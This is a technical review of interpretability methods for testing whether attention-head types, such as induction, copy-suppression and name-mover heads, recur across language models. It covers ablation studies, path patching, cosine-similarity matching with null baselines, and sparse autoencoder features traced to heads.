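A signature shows what a model loses without a head, but not how much of what the head does is covered by the proposed function. One can test this by keeping only that function and removing the rest.

McDougall and colleagues did so with copy-suppression-preserving ablation. For each token that the head attends to, they kept only the part of its output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept this part only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most likely to predict next. In "All's fair in love and", this leaves the head's push against "love". Mean ablation replaces everything else. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

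share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head mean-ablated)

where D measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. If D is 0.02 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, copy suppression explains 75% of the effect.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a similar test of attention patterns in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In models with two attention layers and no MLPs, Redwood's researchers replaced a head's real attention pattern with an ideal one and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and the usual induction targets recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

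By this measure, the textbook description explains almost all of the previous-token head's contribution but only about two-thirds of the induction head's. Redwood's later post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested hypotheses about the mechanism in one such model. A simple hypothesis, similar to that of Olsson and colleagues, explained 35% of the loss, and a somewhat more general one explained 89%. An induction head in another model could match the simple description equally well and still differ in what the description leaves out.

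### The name circuit in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to follow a whole circuit across models. They used 70 sentences from the Mary and John task, each paired with an altered version that reversed the correct answer. They worked backwards in three steps. The first covered the name movers and copy-suppression heads, which act directly on the logits. The second covered the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, the subject of the second clause. The third covered the induction and duplicate-token heads, which signal to the S-inhibition heads that the name is repeated.

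To count as relevant, a head had to score above 10% on the functional test for its type, and removing it had to reduce the lead of the correct name. The test for name movers measured how often an attended name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most. The test for copy-suppression heads measured how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explained. The 10% threshold did not apply to S-inhibition heads, which had to alter the name movers' attention in a particular way, or to induction and duplicate-token heads, which needed only an above-average attention score. The researchers then inspected the attention patterns of the induction and duplicate-token heads.

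At each step, Tigges and colleagues added up the absolute effects of the heads they had classified and divided by the absolute effects of all heads that could act there:

| Step | Share of the effect from the classified heads |
|---|---|
| Name movers and copy-suppression heads acting on the logits | Above 70% |
| S-inhibition heads acting on the name movers | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads acting on the S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

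These figures hold for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for many points during training. They exclude Pythia-70M, which did not learn the task, and the two largest Pythia models, which would have needed too much computation. The shares stayed fairly steady even when individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, for example, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion.

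The results support weak universality for this task, though up to half of the effect at the two earlier steps may come from heads outside the named types. The shares would be more informative with a null baseline, such as the share for an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

The Pythia-160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits of the larger models did. It could still pass the third step because induction heads also count there. So the models can share the algorithm as Tigges and colleagues describe it, even though one of them doesn't use a head type that the others use. The search covered only heads that affect the circuit, so Pythia-160M might also contain a duplicate-token head that isn't involved in this task.

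The requirement that removal be harmful would also exclude the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small, which gave the type its name. These heads lower the logit of the correct name, so the model favours that name more without them. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps the model. The heads perform the same function in both models, but removing them has opposite effects.

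These models all belong to the Pythia family, which share an architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order. Results from five sizes of Pythia are therefore much weaker evidence of universality than results from five unrelated models would be. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond Pythia.

### One head at a time in eight small models

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight models from three families. In each model, Saldaña Ulloa zero-ablated the head with the highest induction score, measured how much worse the model became at completing a repeated sequence, and compared this with the effects of ablating 24 randomly chosen heads from the same model. The z-score below is the number of standard deviations by which the effect of ablating the top-scoring head exceeded the average for the random heads.

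| Model | Heads | Top induction score | Loss of ability | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 72 | 0.946 | 0.097 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.935 | −0.056 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| OPT-125M | 144 | 0.937 | 0.466 | 9.57 |
| OPT-350M | 384 | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 0.869 | 1.413 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 0.978 | 1.652 | 4.25 |
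| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.971 | 0.094 | 2.07 |

Every model has a head with a score of at least 0.869, but the effect was significant only in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each had a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 random heads. Saldaña Ulloa did not correct for running eight tests. If none of the heads mattered, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 28%, but three false positives would be unlikely.

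The contrast is especially clear between GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, which have the same number of heads and top induction scores that differ by only 0.002. Removing the top-scoring head from OPT-125M did far more damage than removing a random head, while GPT-2 small performed slightly better without its top-scoring head.

Comparing against random heads also changes the ranking of the models. Removing the induction head caused a loss 15 times as large in Pythia-70M as in Pythia-410M, but only the loss in Pythia-410M was significant. Pythia-70M has just 48 heads, and removing almost any of them can apparently do a lot of damage. Raw losses alone would have made its induction head look much more important than the one in Pythia-410M.

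### Why a small effect does not rule out a type

**Redundancy.** Suppose two heads each raise the logit of the right answer by 3 relative to the only alternative. The model gives the right answer a probability of 99.8% with both heads, 95.3% with one, and 50% with neither. Removing either head alone lowers the probability by only 4.5 points and doesn't change the model's top answer, even though the two heads together account for its entire preference for the right answer. In a model with only one such head, removing it would lower the probability by 45 points.

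Olsson and colleagues note that normalization before the logits can hide the importance of heads that do similar things. In models with MLPs, an MLP might also use information from two heads and still work reasonably well with only one of them. They therefore considered their ablations strong evidence about small attention-only models and only suggestive evidence about models with MLPs.

**Self-repair.** Other parts of a model can compensate for a missing head. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over part of the work. The negative name movers also suppressed the correct name less. Researchers have found similar compensation between the layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B and call it the Hydra effect.

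Backup heads are hard to find by removing heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small, leaving out the three main name movers. When it ranked them by the damage from removing each head alone, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, not much better than chance. When it ranked them by how much that damage grew after the name movers were removed, this happened 94% of the time. A researcher who tested only single heads in the intact model would probably have missed most of the eight known backups.

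According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), apparent repair can come from heads that already oppose each other in the intact model. Suppose a name mover raises the correct name's logit by 5 and a copy-suppression head responds by lowering it by 2. When the name mover is removed, the copy-suppression head has nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. The name mover then appears less important than it is, even though no backup head has compensated for its removal. On the name task, all seven heads that fitted the paper's account offset the effects of other heads in this way.

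Both processes can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one after another from Pythia-410M. The backup heads contributed more, while copy suppression fell almost to zero. The paper also measures repair in OPT and Llama models. The same kind of head will look less important in a model that compensates more.

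Tigges and colleagues found that larger models use more heads for the same role. Removing one induction head may therefore remove most of the function in a small model but only a little of it in a large one. This could help explain why the loss was so much smaller in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-160M, although the effect is hard to distinguish from self-repair because only one head was tested in each model.

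### Why a large effect does not establish a type

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, describe "universal heads" in three Llama models and two Qwen models. Here "universal" means that a head affects many tasks, which is a different property from occurring in many models. The researchers zero-ablated the heads individually and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

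| Model and head | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1.29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −8.4 | −23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 0.27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

The two Llama heads have almost the same profile, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and even the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B heads have a similarity of 0.90. All the universal heads are in the first two layers. This evidence does not establish that they are one functional type, because the damage from removing them is too general to show what they do. Without head 1.29, Llama-3.1-8B kept repeating a sentence on mathematics problems and gave the same function for every problem in one coding test. Any failure that stops a model from producing coherent text would lower its scores in much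 the same way.

Bair and colleagues report only one clue to a mechanism. Another universal head in Llama-3.1-8B, head 0.31, attends overwhelmingly to the start token, and they suggest it may help create attention sinks. If so, the damage might come from disturbing how later heads distribute their attention.

An effect confined largely to one kind of task can also mislead. Removing heads 15.13 and 16.21 from the same model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 35 points and had little effect on unrelated tasks. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work on simple arithmetic had found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number and 15.13 to the second. Tests on broad tasks would make both look like mathematics heads. Telling them apart requires a task in which only one of the numbers changes.

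### How the method and the number of heads change the comparison

Differences in software alone can make results incomparable. An attention layer's output matrix mixes the results of all its heads, so the researcher has to remove a head's contribution before that step. An easy mistake is to zero part of the layer's output afterwards, which affects every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared the two methods on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The effects of individual heads under one method were almost uncorrelated with their effects under the other (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. With the correct method, the ranking was nearly the same on two separate sets of examples (a rank correlation of 0.974).

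The choice between zero and mean ablation can also determine whether a difference appears. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation for its main results because, in its tests, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. These results show that removing the heads completely harms the model's performance, which is a weaker finding than that the model uses the information the heads carry.

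Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, show how much the results can depend on the number of heads removed. They mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads by prefix-matching score in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared this with removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. One task gave the model ten labelled examples and required it to recognise repeating sequences such as X H X H. Another gave it 20 examples and required it to sort pairs of words into four classes. The labels were meaningless words such as "Foo", so the model had to rely on the examples.

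| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B, repetition | InternLM2-20B, repetition | Llama-3-8B, word pairs | InternLM2-20B, word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| Top 1% | 59.7% | 73.4% | 55.9% | 78.3% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Top 3% | 51.5% | 72.5% | 42.3% | 54.8% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% | 68.6% | 74.6% |

In both models, removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did more damage than removing random ones, which is good evidence that these heads help models learn from examples. How similar the models look depends on how many heads are removed. On word pairs, the loss after removing 1% of heads was 12 times as large in Llama-3-8B as in InternLM2-20B (25.4 points against 2.1). After removing 3%, it was only 1.5 times as large (39.0 against 25.6). Someone who tested only the 1% removal might have concluded that InternLM2-20B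 hardly uses these heads for the task.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that an induction head would be expected to use. In most cases this did about as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually did more. This suggests that the heads matter because of where they attend. However, on the letter tasks the block covered labels, line breaks and colons, so it would also have disabled a head that read the labels without doing induction.

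Removing progressively more heads avoids having to pick one percentage to remove. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) does this for induction heads and for function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, using two ablation methods. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on heads in a ranking until none are left. It compares the results with those from removing heads in five random orders.

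The resulting curves still need a common scale. Twenty heads are 14% of GPT-2 small but only 0.4% of Llama-3.1-70B, so two models' curves can match when plotted against the number of heads removed but differ when plotted against the percentage. If, on both scales, both models lose the function sooner than they do when random heads are removed, the finding does not depend on the choice of scale.

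## Matching heads pair by pair on the same text

Attention scores, weight tests and ablations all require the researcher to first guess what a head does, but pairwise matching does not. The researcher runs both models on the same text, scores how similar each head in one model is to each head in the other, and keeps the best matches. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336, so comparing them means scoring 48,384 pairs.

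The method can find counterparts for heads that nobody has named, but it doesn't show what those heads do. The results depend on how the researcher scores each pair, the rule used to choose matches, and the score unrelated heads would get.

### Cosine similarity of attention patterns

Suppose that both models split the text into the same tokens, and that heads a and b have the attention patterns A and B. Treating each pattern as one long list of numbers gives

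cosine(a, b) = Σ A(i, j) B(i, j) / (√Σ A(i, j)² × √Σ B(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of positions. Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

On "the cat sat", the toy head from the first section has a cosine of 0.88 with a perfect previous-token head and 0.95 with a head that spreads its attention evenly. Part of both scores comes from the first row of the pattern, which is the same for every head because the first token can only attend to itself. Without that row, the scores fall to 0.82 and 0.91.

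The score also mostly reflects the positions where the heads concentrate their attention, because a row with all its weight on one token adds 1 to the sum of squares, while a row spread evenly over 50 tokens adds only 0.02. It also doesn't measure what the heads write.

### How the first token inflates similarity

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, and this alone can make two unrelated heads look alike. For example, one head might have the attention row (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another (0.8, 0, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94, even though the heads attend to different tokens after the first. Without the first token, the rows are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and their cosine similarity is 0.

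More generally, if both heads give a share s of their attention to the first token and each gives the rest to a different token, the cosine is s²/(s² + (1 − s)²). This is 0.50 when s is 0.5 and 0.997 when s is 0.95, so heads score higher the less attention they give to the text after the first token.

Dropping the first token can also cause problems. As with previous-token scores, rescaling the remaining weights hides how little attention they represent, and those weights may be mostly noise. It is safer to report the similarity with and without the first token, along with the share of attention each head gives that token.

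### Correlating activations

One can also compare what the heads produce. If a and b are two numbers that the models compute at every token, their correlation is

r = average[(a − ā)(b − b̄)] / (σ_a σ_b)

where ā and b̄ are the averages and σ_a and σ_b the standard deviations. A head produces a vector, however, so the researcher has to decide which of its numbers to correlate with which.

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, matched heads in two stages. They compared five training runs of BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions, using about 100,000 sentences from books. Each head in BERT produces 64 numbers before the output matrix. For every pair of heads, they correlated all 64 numbers in one head with all 64 in the other, then paired up the numbers to maximize the total correlation, which they used as the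 score for the two heads. They then paired up the heads in each layer to maximize the total score.

In one study, the goal was to average the weights of two models without ruining the result. Matching the numbers within each head but keeping the heads in their original order left the averaged model's loss at worst 4.13 above that of the original models. Allowing the heads to change places cut this to 3.71. The drop suggests that many heads match better with a head at a different place in the order, which fits the fact that the order is arbitrary. Even after matching, the average correlation in each layer was no higher than 0.3.

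Two heads can carry the same information even when the correlation is only 0.3. As with the weights, a head's 64 numbers can be rotated without changing the head's final output. If two heads differed only by a random rotation, and the numbers were uncorrelated and varied equally, a number in one head would typically have a correlation of about 0.1 in magnitude with a number in the other, and about 0.3 with the best match among the 64. Attention patterns avoid this problem because rotating a head's internal coordinates doesn't change them.

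### Three ways to pick the matches

Once every pair has a score, the researcher needs a rule for choosing matches. The rules can disagree even for two models with three heads each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

*Best match* takes the highest score in each row, which pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2. *Mutual best match* keeps a pair only if each head is the other's highest-scoring match. B1 and B2 both score highest with A1, and B3 scores highest with A3, so only A1–B1 is kept.

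*One-to-one assignment* pairs every head exactly once so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every combination. Here the best assignment is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of 2.15. It leaves out A1–B1, the most similar pair in the table, because including that pair would lower the total to 1.70.

With a cut-off of 0.55, the share of heads that have a counterpart ranges from a third to all of them:

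| Rule | Pairs | Heads with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, starting from model A | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2 | 3 of 3 |
| Best match, starting from model B | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A3 | 2 of 3 |
| Mutual best match | A1–B1 | 1 of 3 |
| One-to-one assignment | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 2 of 3 |

Best match is suited to testing whether every head in model A resembles some head in model B. It is often right for functional types, because a model with three induction heads can share the type with a model that has only one. Mutual best match would pair at most one of the three and leave the others without a counterpart. Mutual best match is more useful for identifying a head's specific counterpart.

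One-to-one assignment fits the strongest claim, that the heads of two models correspond individually. But it pairs all the heads it can, including those with no good partner, so it needs a cut-off as well. The pairs also depend on one another. If the score for A2–B2 rose from 0.30 to 0.80, the best assignment would become A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, and A1 would get a new partner although none of its own scores had changed.

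When models differ in size, one-to-one assignment also needs a rule for the layers and heads left over. Bar-Shalom and colleagues first match layers by relative depth, then match as many heads in each pair of layers as the smaller layer has. With a 12-layer reference model and a 24-layer target model, layers 1, 2 and 3 are matched with layers 2, 4 and 6, and so on. The target's odd-numbered layers are never matched, so the method cannot pair a reference head with its true counterpart if that counterpart is in one of those layers.

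They describe each head by a single number, its average LookbackLens ratio, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. Two heads with the same average can attend to quite different words. Matching still improved a detector of false statements that used these ratios. On models it had not been trained on, its score rose from 51.5 to 57.1, where 50 is chance, with gains on five of the six models. The monitor that Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed to work without matching scored 69.4.

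### Matching heads across training runs

Bali and colleagues used best match in their study of separate training runs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a head a in one run and a head b in the same layer of another run. Calculate the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on each of P prompts.
2. Average the similarity over the prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other run and keep the highest average.
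4. Do the same for all the other runs and average the results.

With N runs, the stability of head a is

stability(a) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_n max_b [1/P × Σ_p cosine(a, b on prompt p)]

Averaging over prompts before choosing the match is important because a head could otherwise have a different partner for every prompt and still score high.

The average in step 4 can hide a split between runs, just as a layer's average can hide a split between heads. A head with moderate stability might belong to a clear type that appears in only some runs.

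Bali and colleagues also allowed matches across layers, which increases the number of candidates for each head from 8 to 64 in a model with eight layers of eight heads. Stability rose slightly, but it could not have fallen, because the original candidates were still available. It is more informative that most matches were in the same layer, since only one in eight would be there by chance. Heads in the middle layers more often found their best match in a neighbouring layer, so matching only within the same layer misses some of their counterparts.

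A head can have a high stability score without having one particular counterpart in another run. Bali and colleagues compared the heads within each layer and found that those in the early and late layers were the most alike. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, any of them will match any head in the corresponding layer of another run. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, so a match of 0.80 there may be better evidence of a specific correspondence than a match of 0.95 in the first layer.

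### What unrelated heads would score

A similarity of 0.70 means little without a null baseline. The baseline depends strongly on the length of the text, because an early token has few places to attend to. Suppose that two unrelated heads each put all their attention on one randomly chosen position in every row. Their rows agree with probability 1 at the first token, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. For a text of n tokens, their expected cosine is therefore

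(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

| Tokens | Expected cosine of two random heads |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.09 |

Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens in longer text. But some of the fall would have occurred even for unrelated heads, and the stability formula doesn't correct for this, so raw similarity can't be used to compare two models tested on prompts of different lengths. Heads in trained models spread their attention more widely than the random heads here and often attend to the first token in common, so the true baseline similarity between unrelated heads is probably higher.

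Choosing the best of several candidates raises the baseline further. With five tokens and eight random candidates, the best match on a single prompt has an expected cosine of 0.72, up from 0.46 without selection. Averaging over 20 prompts before choosing, as in the stability study, lowers this to about 0.51. The random heads in a baseline therefore have to go through the same selection as the real heads, because almost any match would look impressive if the best of 336 real heads were compared with the average random head.

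Researchers met these problems earlier when matching neurons. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) correlated the activations of neurons in image-recognition networks trained from different random weights. They paired the neurons both by best match and by one-to-one assignment, and found that some features appeared reliably in several networks while others did not. Wherever the two rules gave different partners, at least two neurons in one network had the same best match in the other.

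Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) added a baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another training run, then subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing the other run's neurons within each layer. The mixing preserves much of the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons, so the difference is how much better the real neurons match than random combinations of them. By this measure, only 1–5% of neurons were universal.

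A similar baseline for attention heads could replace each head in the second model with a random weighted average of the heads in its layer. If a real head matched no better than these mixtures, there would be little reason to treat it as the counterpart of the head in the first model.

Another option is to compare the heads on two different texts of the same length. Any remaining agreement must come from position rather than the words. This baseline would be misleading for previous-token heads, which have the same pattern on every text and would score as high on different texts as on the same one. Their similarity is real but depends only on position. For induction heads, the similarity should largely disappear unless both texts repeat at the same distance.

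### When the tokenizers differ

Cosine similarity requires the rows and columns of the two patterns to stand for the same pieces of text. If the models use different tokenizers, one can merge the tokens of each word by summing the attention *to* them and averaging the attention *from* them. This makes the patterns the same size, but it can make identical heads look different.

Two perfect previous-token heads can get a low similarity score if their models split words differently. In the phrase "on Wednesday", Mistral-7B keeps "Wednesday" whole, so all the attention from that word goes to "on". Llama-2-7B splits it into three pieces, and only the first attends to "on". After the pieces are merged, the word gives 1/3 of its attention to "on" and 2/3 to itself. The cosine between the two rows is then only 0.45. Using only words that are single tokens in both models avoids the problem, as it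 does for previous-token scores.

Maiorca and colleagues compared the heads character by character, which needs no merging. They ranked the characters, subtracted the average for each of 50 stretches of the document, and correlated what was left. Without the subtraction, a shared tendency to attend to the start of a document could have produced agreement on its own.

Their values are the total attention each token receives, which one could also calculate for a single head. But these totals don't show which tokens the attention comes from. A head that always attends to the previous token and a head that always attends to the current one both give nearly every token a total of 1, so one needs the full attention pattern to tell them apart.

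### Agreement and disagreement in 67 models

Maiorca and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between one model and the average of the other 66. The correlation between two individual models is 0.76, which is the relevant reference for comparing two models. Averaging raises the correlation because it cancels out the quirks of individual models, and averaging about 20 models gives almost all of the increase.

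Two training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed agreed at 0.90, so 1 is not a realistic maximum. Deleting punctuation and spaces slightly raised the agreement between models, so the agreement does not come from shared attention to commas and full stops.

The models agreed much less about how attention divides among heads at different depths:

| Pairs of models | Which places receive attention | Share of attention by depth |
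|---|---|---|
| A model and one trained from it | 0.94–0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same family | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Same architecture, different lab or family | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Different lab and data (first column) or different architecture (second) | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Baseline: different documents (first column) or shuffled heads (second) | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The groups are not exactly the same in the two columns, so small differences between columns mean little, but the fall to 0.37 is much larger. Models with the same architecture but from different families still had a correlation of 0.82, which suggests that architecture strongly influences the depths at which heads write most.

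The figure of 0.87 is not evidence that the models have matching heads, because models can give weight to the same words while dividing the work differently among their heads. Maiorca and colleagues also examined Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention heads, and measured how strongly each input token influenced their output. This influence agreed with the attention of the 67 models about as well as a transformer's influence did, so the agreement seems to come from the text and the shared task of predicting it. They also prove that, under some further assumptions, sufficiently smooth models with similar predictions must depend on similar parts of the input.

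The 0.37 correlation is equally uninformative about individual heads, because it compares only ten numbers per model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, each depth bin combines about 34 heads. Suppose a bin in one model has four heads with shares of 4%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and the same bin in another model has four heads with 1% each. The two bins have the same value, but no head in one matches a head in the other. Conversely, the correlation between the bins could be zero even if every head had an exact counterpart at a different depth in the other model.

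The bins also measure only how much heads write. Every head has the same total attention, so the differences between heads come entirely from weighting attention by the size of what each head writes. Maiorca and colleagues had to approximate this size by giving every head in a layer the same average value size. An exact measure, the size of each head's output, gave a similar correlation of 0.44 between architectures. Neither measure would distinguish an induction head from a previous-token head that wrote equally large vectors.

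The bins can show whether models concentrate their attention output at similar depths. A rank correlation of 0.37 over ten bins could easily arise by chance for a single pair of models, but this one is an average over 2,031 pairs, and shuffling the heads reduces it to zero. Models with different architectures therefore share a weak tendency, which could help narrow the search for a head's counterpart but could not identify it.

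### Comparing relations within each model

Researchers can also compare models without matching their heads. They measure how things relate to one another inside each model, then check whether those relations are the same across models.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* does this for subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and six models. It runs each model on a prompt with the wrong subject, replaces one head's output with that head's output on a prompt with the right subject, and measures how far the model shifts towards the right verb form. Repeating this for all heads gives every language a map with one number per head. The paper then correlates the maps of two languages within the same model.

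Only these correlations are compared between models. They don't depend on how the heads are numbered, because renumbering the heads rearranges both maps in the same way. The models can also have different numbers of heads.

English is a good test because its regular present-tense verbs change only in the third person singular ("she speaks"). The English maps were more like those of languages with rich verb endings in exactly these cases, and the shift was consistent across models. This suggests that the models organise agreement similarly, reusing heads when a language requires an ending. But it doesn't show which head in one model corresponds to which in another, and the heads in two models could produce the same relations by different mechanisms.

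The paper describes what the important heads do by dividing their attention into three parts: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. For heads that ranked in the top 20 for two languages, the attention profiles in those languages had an average similarity of 0.93. These are the same heads in the same model, so the figure isn't direct evidence about correspondence between models.

Such profiles could be compared across models, but the third part, attention to everything else, can inflate the similarity just as the first token does. In languages with verb endings, the top heads gave on average 29% of their attention to the pronoun, 2% to the infinitive and 69% to everything else. In languages without them, the figures were 18%, 6% and 76%. The paper treats this as a clear contrast, yet the cosine similarity of the two average profiles is 0.98. To judge whether 0.93 is a close match,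 one would need to know how similar two randomly chosen heads from the same top 20 are.

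## Matching features learned from attention outputs

The tests so far describe each head by a score, pattern or signature. If a head does several unrelated jobs, such a description mixes them and may fit none of them well.

Luger and colleagues found that a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 joins the pieces of split words and split years. Earlier work had studied only a third behaviour of this head, attending from one newline to the previous one, which helps the model track the width of a line. Luger and colleagues then looked at the few directions in which the head's query, key and output activations vary most. Newlines, words and years formed separate clusters in all three sets of activations. They treat such clusters as a hint that the behaviours are distinct. Splitting the head into several heads that together reproduce it would test this more directly.

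Split words and years raise this head's previous-token score and most newlines lower it, so the score largely reflects how common each is in the test text. If a head in another model joined split words but ignored newlines, the two heads would share one function and differ in another. Two heads may also match only partly on a single function. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000–1986, although the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999.

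A researcher can also mistake one general function for several. Another head in the same model picks out the right option in multiple-choice questions, but is also active on sentiment labels and in dialogues. Its activations form one continuous cloud, and in each case it seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single function, though they checked only a few examples.

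### Training a dictionary on attention outputs

One way around the problem is to compare smaller units than heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, learned such units from the outputs of whole attention layers. At each token, a head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, the weighted sum of its value vectors, before the output matrix acts on them. Joining the numbers from all 12 heads in a layer gives a vector z of length 768. A sparse autoencoder approximates this vector as

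z ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i, with f_i = max(0, w_i · z + c_i)

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is, w_i is the vector that detects it, and b and c_i are constants. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping most features at zero, either with a penalty on active features or by allowing only a fixed number of them. The learned directions make up the dictionary.

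Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary per layer of GPT-2 small. On average, 3 to 21 features were active per token, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with its dictionary's approximation preserved 76–99% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, with zero ablation as the 0% baseline. The researchers judged about 80% of randomly sampled features to be interpretable.

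Researchers found three families of features in every model they studied, including a two-layer model and Google's Gemma-2B. Some features predict a particular next token by induction, some track local context, such as being inside a question, and some track the topic. This suggests that attention layers in different models do similar kinds of work, but the researchers grouped the features by reading examples and did not match individual features across models.

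### Tracing a feature to heads

The vector z is a list of head outputs placed end to end, so one can cut each feature's direction into one slice per head. Kissane and colleagues define head k's share of feature i as the length of its slice divided by the total length of all slices:

share(i, k) = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

As an example, a layer has four heads that each produce two numbers:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
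|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of the feature's direction | (0.54, 0.72) | (0.30, 0) | (0.18, −0.24) | (0, 0.10) |
| Length | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of length | 56% | 19% | 19% | 6% |
| Share of squared length | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

Head 1 dominates on either measure, but someone who required a share of three quarters would assign the feature to it only when using squared lengths.

The shares also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If head 2's value matrix were twice as large and its output matrix half as large, the head would compute the same function, but its slice would be 0.6 long instead of 0.3 (assuming the dictionary learned the same feature). Head 1's share would then fall from 56% to 47%. Multiplying each slice by the head's output matrix before measuring its length removes this problem, because the result is what the head writes to the residual stream.

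A head's share describes the feature's direction but doesn't show whether that head activates the feature on a particular text. To find which heads do, Kissane and colleagues split the feature's input, w_i · z, into one term per head. If the four heads in the example contributed 0.2, 1.5, 0.3 and 0 on some sentence, head 2 would supply 75% of the input even though its share is 19%. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Progress on Attention* that features of this kind don't belong to fixed heads, because the contributions vary with the prompt. It is therefore safer to report the shares together with each head's contribution, averaged over many texts on which the feature is active.

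Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the largest shares for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions. This estimate depends on human judgement and on only ten features per head. For one head, 10.2, they also tested for multiple functions without using the dictionary. Its features involved copying digits and completing web addresses, and on test sets for both tasks, ablating 10.2 did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer.

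The features can also reveal differences between heads of the same functional type. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads, but the top features of 5.1 mostly require at least two matching tokens. On random text, the induction score of 5.1 rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the matching prefix grew from one token to two or more, while 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one token. In natural text examples with longer matches, replacing the earlier of two matching tokens lowered the score of 5.1 from 0.55 to 0.05, but 5.5 still scored 0.43. Someone looking for the counterpart of 5.1 in another model should therefore test several prefix lengths.

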